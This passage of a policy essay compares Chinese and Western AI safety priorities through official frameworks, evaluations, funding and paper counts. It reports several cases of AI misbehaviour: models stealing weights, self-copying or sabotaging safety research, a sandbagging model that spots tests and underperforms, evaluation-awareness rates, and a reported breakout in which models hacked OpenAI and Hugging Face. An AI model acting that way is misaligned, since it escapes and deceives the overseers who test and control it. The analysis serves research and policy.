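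TC260's entry on interrupted chip supplies is also missing from the Western lists. The difference on robots is smaller. TC260 gives embodied AI its own category, while the Singapore contributors exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Western engineers do study robot safety, but under other headings.

Some problems appear only in Western agendas. The British control team concentrates on AI systems used inside the companies that build them, where a model might steal its own weights, set up an unauthorised copy of itself or sabotage safety research. China's rules mostly apply once a company offers a service to the public. Version 3.0 of the Framework gives guidance for research and development and warns about self-improving AI, but China has nothing comparable to the British work on internal use.

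The Singapore Consensus calls for hardware that can prove what a data centre is running without revealing a company's secrets. Countries could use it to check whether others were keeping an agreement. TC260 calls for international norms on catastrophic risk but has not identified verification as a technical problem, even though such norms would probably depend on it.

### Present harms and future ones

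A common summary is that China works on present harms and the West on future ones. This fits China's binding rules and finished standards well, as they deal with chatbot answers, labels and personal data. It also fits part of the British agenda, where the alignment team is planning for superintelligence.

The summary is out of date as a description of what Chinese officials write about. TC260 described an AI takeover in 2024, and The Straits Times reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative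 outlet. The article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Western and international research agendas also address present harms. Much of the Singapore list concerns harm that is already happening, such as suicides after conversations with chatbots. The list cites an estimate that realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. Most of NIST's twelve risks are also problems with products in use today, and the British institute has a team dedicated to crime.

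Western governments also disagree with one another and with their own companies. Britain funds research on aligning systems more capable than people, a topic NIST's two documents don't cover. When several American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in September 2026, both Donald Trump and China's foreign ministry rejected the idea.

Lee proposes a better distinction. According to Lee, Americans argue about safety against speed, or how fast models should advance given people's ability to test and secure them, while Chinese officials argue about control against speed, or how to spread AI through the economy without weakening the party's command of information and society. This explains why agent security ranks high in China even though agents are a new danger, since they are spreading quickly and the state wants people to use them. It also explains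 why scalable oversight ranks low, since that problem concerns future models more than today's services and doesn't obviously threaten the party. However, Lee's distinction is about political debate, and it describes Chinese ministries better than Chinese scientists.

### Chinese authors of the joint documents

Five of the 14 steering committee members for the Singapore Consensus work at Chinese institutions, as do at least 14 other contributors.

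| Role | Names |
|---|---|
| Steering committee | Andrew Yao (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute), Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin (Tsinghua), Zhou Bowen (Shanghai AI Lab), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |
| Lead writer | Oskar Galeev (Concordia AI), one of three |
| Contributors, research bodies | Hu Naying and Liu Bo (CAICT); Hu Xia, Meng Ling Yu, Shao Jing and Xu Jia (Shanghai AI Lab); Pan Xudong (Fudan); Xu Wei (Tsinghua); Du Yuejin (Zhejiang University) |
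| Contributors, companies | Liu Dapeng (Alibaba), Yang Xiaofang (Ant Group), Sunny Yuqing Sun (ByteDance), Xiao Yajun (Huawei), Tian Tian (RealAI) |

The purpose of the *International AI Safety Report* is to summarise evidence, and the Singapore contributors describe their own list as its complement. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled the 2026 edition (Liu and Yuan, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Chinese scientists have taken part since the first edition, in January 2025, for which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the expert panel and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers.

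These are prominent Chinese scientists, some of them close to the state, and they were willing to put their names to a document that treats deception, oversight and loss of control as research priorities. That counts against the idea that only Westerners take these problems seriously. The list isn't evidence of how many of their colleagues agree, because people who attend a conference on AI safety have usually already decided that the subject matters. Each contributor also may not accept every line, since the writers sought broad agreement among more than 100 people.

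It shows even less about government policy. The contributors took part as individuals, and none came from the CAC or the science ministry. Britain's institute, the EU's AI Office, an Indian ministry and the Japanese and Korean safety institutes all had staff among the contributors. No American government body did, so the absence of regulators is not unique to China.

Scientists' priorities can differ widely from official ones, as Zhou Bowen's two roles show. In Singapore, Zhou helped to steer a document that includes a section on assessing loss of control. Zhou also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, but TC260's priorities for 2026 mention neither loss of control nor alignment. Zhou may well favour both subjects, but neither is easy to turn into a standard.

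## Whether frontier-risk language reflects a real research priority

Official warnings about extreme risks are not enough to show that the Chinese state treats those risks as a research priority. TC260 can write about threats to human survival while the money, tests and research go elsewhere. In Singapore, Zhou Bowen could likewise endorse research on loss of control without committing any Chinese ministry to fund it.

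### A test in six steps

A real priority should leave traces outside the document that announces it. For any given risk, there are six things to look for:

1. An official document names the risk.
2. An official body pairs it with a technical measure.
3. A standard covers it.
4. Testers evaluate models for it.
5. A public funder asks for research on it.
6. Researchers publish papers about it.

Standards and funding are the best evidence of what the state wants. A standard takes years of work, and funding one subject means turning down scientists who study another, whereas a drafting committee can name a risk in one sentence. Papers are weaker evidence than standards or funding because professors choose many of their own subjects. Official mentions, standards, funding and papers can appear in any order, and a new risk may lack some of them only because nobody has had time to act.

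| Step | Content security | Help with cyberattacks | Models that hide their abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Yes | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| Paired with a measure | Yes | Yes, though poorly at first | Partly |
| In a standard | In force | Finished or in preparation | No |
| Evaluated | Yes, before launch | Yes, by CAICT | Yes, by Shanghai AI Lab |
| Funded | Yes | Red-teaming only | Not by name |
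| Studied in papers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Content security passes all six steps, so it is possible to pass the test. AI help with cyberattacks passes most of them and is probably the frontier risk that Chinese institutions take most seriously.

### Tracing a model that hides its abilities

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can break into computer networks. It can, but it recognises the test and deliberately does badly. The developer then releases it with weak safeguards because the results made it look harmless.

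CAICT included "alignment resistance" among its frontier risks in a report of 24 November 2025, according to Concordia AI. TC260 later listed the same risk in version 3.0 of the Framework.

Hidden abilities are less fully paired with countermeasures. TC260 treats them as an inherent risk, and version 3.0 of its framework has a chapter of countermeasures for inherent risks in general. CAICT gives the most specific advice, on honeypots and disguised tests, but Chinese developers are not required to follow it.

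TC260 has no standard on deception, and its priorities for 2026 do not include one. Writing one would be difficult but possible. Testers could give a model 200 hacking problems labelled as a safety test and 200 similar ones presented as paid work. If the model solved 60% of the labelled problems and 80% of the disguised ones, the gap would be about four and a half times its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a gap of three percentage points with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,900 problems of each kind. The standard would have to set the largest acceptable gap and the minimum number of problems.

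Such a test works only if the model doesn't recognise the disguised problems as a test. In late October 2026 a Chinese testing organisation, Fangcun Yueqian (方寸跃迁), published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model showed signs of knowing it was in a test 77% to 95% of the time when the safety conflict was obvious. The rate fell to between 25% and 67% when the testers presented the tasks as ordinary engineering or research, according to *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These figures measure awareness of a test, and a model can suspect a test without lowering its score. But if the model saw through half the disguises, a comparison between labelled and disguised problems would underestimate sandbagging.

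State-backed testers have also worked on deception. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers reports that the tests covered strategic deception, a subject China had rarely engaged with before, and that the lab used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software. Version 1.5 of the lab's technical report, from February 2026, still covers strategic deception, as well as cyber offence, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. This work meets the evaluation step, although no developer has to submit a model for these tests.

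Funding is the other gap, since no public call for proposals lists AI deception as a topic. Some state money must still reach this research through Shanghai AI Lab's budget, but the amount isn't public.

Chinese researchers began studying frontier risks early. In 2024, AI Safety in China reported Chinese work on "weak-to-strong deception", the danger that a strong model supervised by a weaker one will behave well only where its supervisor can check. Since then, Fudan University has studied "evaluation faking", and Peking University has led a broad paper on AI deception.

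The evidence therefore does not show that the state has committed its authority or money to frontier-risk research. Chinese scientists were publishing on AI deception about two years before TC260 described models that deceive evaluators, which suggests that the official wording on deception followed the research more than it shaped it.

### Five arguments that the priority is real

Loss of control became more prominent and more concrete with each version of the Framework. According to AI Safety in China, the CAC flagged loss of control and biological risks in the weeks before version 3.0. The changes also followed real events. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI models broke out of a training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. TC260's new box describes models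 breaking into outside systems, so its drafters evidently knew of such incidents.

The wording has become sharper mainly in non-binding documents, which weakens this argument. The national standard on generative AI, which affects whether a company can launch a chatbot, dropped the earlier passage on deception and weapons. According to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate on AI governance has also had limited influence on policy.

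Expert proposals on AI safety can go well beyond what officials emphasise. In a report from the World Internet Conference in November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts proposed emergency procedures that included suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. The CAC organises the conference, so the proposal may have reached relevant officials. But Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

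**The Framework mainly addresses domestic bodies.** If officials wrote it for Chinese regulators and companies, it is more likely to express what they intend. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the Framework is primarily a guide for the Chinese bureaucracy and secondarily a way to lead by example abroad. They point out that TC260 released version 2.0 at the CAC's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. China used the UN meetings to present an initiative on spreading AI through other countries' economies. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge evidence that the Framework is also aimed abroad, such as its official English translation and TC260's statement that version 1.0 was meant to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

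I find their reading of the audience convincing, but it settles less than it seems to.

A document written for domestic readers can still contain passages that nobody expects them to act on. Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer themselves expect control of political content to remain the top priority.

The Framework's guidance can become standards, as it did after version 1.0. So far, labels and chatbot content have progressed furthest toward standards, but the CAC was already regulating both before the Framework existed. Loss of control and safety alignment have not yet progressed as far.

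Shanghai AI Lab's work is the best evidence that state-backed laboratories test for frontier risks. The lab sorts results by "yellow lines" and "red lines", and holds that safety and capability should advance together. But Lee judges that China's frontier-risk community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries, and the lab has no known power to hold back a model that crosses a red line.

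Leading Chinese AI developers have published few safety results for specific models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety results to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

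That count probably makes current practice look worse than it is, because it goes back to a time when few developers anywhere published such results. Companies may also test in private. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. But outside researchers can't check or build on unpublished results. DeepSeek was also missing from the second round of industry safety commitments in July 2025, as AI Frontiers points out.

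On 14 October 2026 ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, announced a department for "Alignment & Preparedness" and began recruiting worldwide. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. A new department is better evidence of a research priority than a signed pledge, because the company has to pay staff, though this one has had little time to produce anything.

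**Researchers publish more papers.** This argument has the best numbers behind it, and they need some unpacking.

### What the paper counts measure

Concordia AI has counted Chinese papers on frontier AI safety since 2023. The early figures come from Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), and the later ones come from EconoTimes's description of the organization's July 2026 report.

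| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months of 2023 | 6 | 13, under a looser definition |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Not given |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI included a paper if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and the work concerned large models or AI for science. It left out safety research on smaller models. It called a group a "key group" if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three such papers.

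Output rose by 58% in the ten months to April 2026, from 36 papers to 57, which is almost four times the level of early 2024. The rise is unlikely to be noise. It is a little over twice the variation expected if papers appeared at random around a steady rate, and the longer trend is also upward.

The cause is harder to establish. Chinese AI research has grown overall, and the counts don't show whether safety's share of it has grown too. More researchers also use large models now, so work that the definition would once have excluded may now qualify. Any rise in papers also helps more groups reach the threshold of three.

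The counts also do not show that the state asked for the work. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, where scientists may be following international conferences more than Chinese plans. Shanghai AI Lab, the clearest link to the state, co-authored about one paper in ten. At that rate, it would have contributed to about six of the papers in April.

Alignment was the most common subject of Chinese AI safety research in 2024, and work on interpreting frontier models was scarce. By then Chinese researchers were also testing whether models seek power or would help with chemical weapons, so the growth in research wasn't confined to content security.

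Concordia AI also measures the models themselves through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. These findings concern frontier AI in general rather than Chinese developers specifically. A risk index can also rise because models become more capable, even if their safeguards get no worse. Still, the increase in papers has not yet led to a visible improvement in safety against loss of control.

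Much of this evidence comes through one organisation, Concordia AI, which counts the papers, runs the monitoring platform, helped Shanghai AI Lab write its risk framework and belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety. Concordia knows the field unusually well but has an interest in showing that the field is growing. The SemiAnalysis count is useful partly because Concordia did not produce it.

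### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

The most direct official statement on priorities is CAICT's report of 24 November 2025. CAICT ranked risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they were and how mature the technology was. Concordia AI summarises the result:

| Priority | Kind of risk | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Serious risks already present in current systems | Severe and likely |
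| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium to low | Loss of control and self-awareness in AGI | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the trial stage, or threats of limited reach | Little harm so far |

CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked a possible catastrophe below chatbots that leak data. This is weaker evidence against a real research priority than it first appears, because CAICT was ranking risks for governance, and a regulator may reasonably deal first with harm that is already happening. But if a solution takes ten years to develop, scientists have to start long before the danger is likely. CAICT partly recognised this by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

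The ranking also depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Suppose data leaks cost 1 million yuan each and happen 100 times a year, for a total of 100 million yuan. A 1 trillion yuan disaster with a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year has an expected cost of 1 billion yuan, ten times as much. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected cost falls to 10 million yuan and the leaks matter more. CAICT's order is sensible only if the chance is very low or if regulators can do little about the disaster yet.

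Events in 2026 have weakened the first of those conditions. CAICT made its ranking before the summer's breakouts and before its own staff reproduced cases of models exceeding their authorisation. It does not appear to have published a new ranking since.

CAICT's report doesn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those dangers. CAICT, itself a Chinese testing body, also observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values.

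### Binding rules and the rank of development

Sceptics can point to China's binding AI rules, which Sheehan and Singer say are driven mainly by control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. A newer regulation on AI companions widens this range slightly by banning virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, though Concordia AI notes that regulators removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet. The regulation protects children from a service already on the market and does not address loss of control.

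Zhou Hui, the legal scholar behind one of the unofficial model AI laws, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. Zhou wants strict conditions on this power so that it isn't abused. Zhou also acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law now.

China's lack of binding rules on frontier risk is weaker evidence about its research priorities than about its regulatory ones. Britain funds a large programme on loss of control without legally requiring companies to prevent it. China could do the same, so the lack of grants is stronger evidence about its research priorities than the lack of a law is.

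Development comes first in official policy. In the opening principles of version 3.0, TC260 gives equal weight to development and safety, then calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). Under the "AI Plus" policy, the State Council wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Lee. No comparable target exists for testing frontier models. Lee adds that political content is a more immediate worry for developers than catastrophic risk, because a violation can endanger the business.

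Safety research can still be a real priority even if it ranks second to adoption. The push for adoption is itself a reason to fund some safety research, because hospitals and banks won't rely on agents that leak data or ignore instructions. This supports work on agent security, but gives much less support to research on models that hide their abilities, since such models may look perfectly reliable to customers.

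### The diplomatic reading and September 2026

A more cynical view is that Chinese officials talk about extreme risks to look responsible abroad. The settings in which they speak lend this some support. Among the Chinese statements on AI risk collected in MIRI's memo, those from serving leaders and diplomats come from occasions such as the World Economic Forum in Davos, the UN Security Council and a meeting between Xi and Joe Biden. At the Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". However, MIRI was looking for signs of willingness to cooperate, so its selection leans towards diplomacy.

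China's November 2025 arms control white paper warned that risks from AI and dual-use chemicals were increasingly prominent, but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters didn't mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests that the government may have included the warning simply to draw attention to a workshop on AI that China had recently co-hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog.

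If frontier-risk language served only diplomacy, Beijing should have used it most when international attention to AI was high, as it was in September 2026. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes AI as a major topic both at the UN General Assembly and during Xi's three-day visit to the White House that month.

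Beijing rejected the proposal. The foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee. A government concerned only with its image could have welcomed the proposal and left the refusal to Trump, who denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy". Beijing's response therefore counts against the view that its frontier-risk language is purely diplomatic. But it doesn't show that Beijing considers the danger imaginary, because the proposal came from American companies ahead of their Chinese rivals, and Chinese officials had reason to see it as a way of preserving that lead.

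Version 3.0 came out about ten days before the summit, but the timing is weak evidence that it was prepared for the meeting, because TC260 has released every version in the second or third week of September, including in years with no such meeting. The changes to the opening principles are stronger evidence of a diplomatic purpose, since they make the Framework easier to present abroad. But the appendix on managing agents is much too detailed for that purpose.

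The two governments then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. The agreement built on earlier talks, including the presidents' meeting in May, which Fudan University had credited with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

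These events fit a government that accepts extreme risk as a reason for monitoring, human control and talks, but not for slower development. That position is compatible with a serious research programme and even seems to need one, because a country that won't slow down depends more on its safeguards working. The incident channel also needs research, because officials can report a model that has escaped its test environment only if somebody has detected it, and both sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident. Chinese funders have barely begun to ask for that research.
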